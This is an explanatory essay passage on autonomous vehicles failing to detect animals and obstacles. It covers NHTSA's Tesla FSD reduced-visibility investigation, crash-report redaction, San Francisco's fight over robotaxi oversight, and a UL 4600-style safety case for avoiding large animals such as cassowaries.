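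A fatal crash can take seven months to be reported. A Tesla using driver assistance was in a fatal crash in poor visibility on 28 November 2023, and the company reported it on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began work on a software update meant to recognise when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. This account comes from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarises a preliminary investigation that the agency opened in October 2024 and upgraded in March 2026.

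NHTSA found nine relevant crashes, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. The system gave no warning or warned only just before impact. In some of the crashes it had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it, so it may also miss smaller objects. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA thinks it may not know about every crash, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented the company from identifying such crashes consistently.

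The next stage is an engineering analysis, which will focus on whether the system detects the problem and alerts the driver in time, according to NHTSA (2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* explains that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and that this step usually comes before a recall. By then more than two years had passed since the fatal crash.

This investigation seems to overlap only slightly with Musk's problem with pets at night, though Potter writes that the overlap is direct. It concerns driver assistance, although the robotaxis also rely on cameras. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of questions to Tesla, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as fog or glare, and a footnote adds that headlights may clear darkness. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify things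 in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare, but it doesn't ask about night, so Tesla could answer without addressing pets in the dark.

Two of the questions could still help outsiders judge the sensor dispute. In one, NHTSA asks for every reduced-visibility test of photon counting, which Tesla had described as a breakthrough against glare. In the other, it asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to the limits of relying on vision alone, but doesn't describe its contents in the letter. If NHTSA published the answers, outsiders would have better evidence than quotations.

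*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how little the public can learn from redacted federal records, even when people have died. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all of the crash narratives they read, and some companies had blacked out the entire text. They recommend banning complete redaction and requiring every company to report its mileage by month and location. To make the reports useful for studying collisions with animals, NHTSA would also need to ask for the animal's species, its approximate size and when the software first detected it.

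Even fast, open reporting begins only after a collision or near-miss. Society might accept learning this way that a car can't detect ducks, but it is a much worse way to learn that a car can't detect camels, because the first collision could kill the passengers.

### San Francisco after KitKat

KitKat's death led to a dispute over who should decide where robotaxis drive. Eight days after the cat died, Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission District on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, introduced a resolution urging the state to let counties vote on whether they want driverless cars, according to Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025). The city can't do this alone because a state commission issues permits for robotaxi services.

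San Francisco had already sought more control in 2024, when its Board of Supervisors backed a state bill that would have kept robotaxis out of an area until the local government passed an ordinance allowing them. Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, withdrew it that year after other legislators objected.

None of the experts whom Mission Local (2025) contacted supported votes by county. Cummings called the idea a "bureaucratic nightmare", though she thinks counties should be able to ask for areas with special conditions to be off limits. Her example was a large homeless encampment, but the same power could keep cars off a road beside a wildlife refuge. Such a restriction would work like Tesla's curfew, except that the company couldn't lift it alone.

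Waymo's answers to Cummings's questions would provide evidence about cats, which a county vote would not. She asked whether the car detected that it had hit something, whether it alerted a remote operator, and whether Waymo had trained its software adequately on cats, dogs and small children by day and night. Other experts told Mission Local that sensors under the car would soon get too dirty to work, which makes the car's memory of what it detected beforehand more important.

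California acted much more firmly when the victim was a person. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, failed to detect a woman pinned underneath it and dragged her 20 feet, and the state revoked the company's licence. No authority appears to have restricted a robotaxi service because an animal died, though the two crashes both happened partly because the car did not take account of what was beneath it. The proposed UN guidance on animals and children under a vehicle would address that cause directly.

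### A safety case for large animals

A regulator can combine these kinds of evidence by asking for a safety case. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard from 2020 that Philip Koopman helped to write, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to set out its claims, the reasoning behind them and the evidence for each, and to have an independent assessor check the result. It also includes long lists of things to consider, and a developer who leaves something out has to explain why.

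UL 4600 requires the developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, not to prove that no unknown hazards remain, which nobody could do. After release, the developer must use safety performance indicators to measure whether the claims still hold. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means that part of the argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers machine learning in road vehicles, including driver assistance. It builds on ISO 21448, the standard for dangers that arise without a fault. Developers following ISO/PAS 8800 specify what their training and test data must contain, look for gaps and justify any they leave. A company moving to Queensland would have to state whether its data need to include cassowaries and justify leaving them out. Neither standard sets a minimum number of encounters or a maximum failure rate, so a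 developer could follow both and still reach a bad conclusion.

Here is a short argument that the car avoids any animal taller than half a metre that comes into view in time for the car to stop.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The company knows roughly how large and fast the animals in the ODD are | Wildlife and collision records, local drivers |
| 2. The car detects test objects of that size within its stopping distance, without naming them | Several hundred varied objects, by day and night |
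| 3. **Weakest step:** it does the same for live animals that were not in its training data | Recordings of species deliberately left out of training |
| 4. After detecting an animal, it slows or stops in time, whichever way the animal moves | Track tests and simulations based on real animal behaviour |
| 5. It rarely brakes for nothing | Many miles of ordinary driving |
| 6. The company will find out if any of this is wrong | Performance indicators, reports from outside |

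The third step is the weakest because the developer can't take a random sample of animals it doesn't know about. Good results with 20 species left out of training are evidence about a cassowary only to the extent that a cassowary resembles them. A cassowary might be similar enough to an emu for the results to apply, but Volvo's engineers could reasonably have thought the same about a kangaroo and a moose, and their system had trouble with kangaroos.

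A performance indicator can partly make up for this. Suppose the company claims that the car detects at least 99% of large animals in time. The company could run a slower, more powerful program over each day's recordings, have people check a random sample, and count the animals that the car detected late or not at all. If that share of animals rose clearly above 1% in Queensland, the company would have to slow the cars or take them off those roads until it fixed the problem.

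However, the reviewing program may miss the same animals as the car if both learned from the same data. The regulator should therefore require at least one check that doesn't depend on the company's software. Rangers could report the time and place of every dead cassowary they find beside a road, and the company could search the recordings of each car that had passed.
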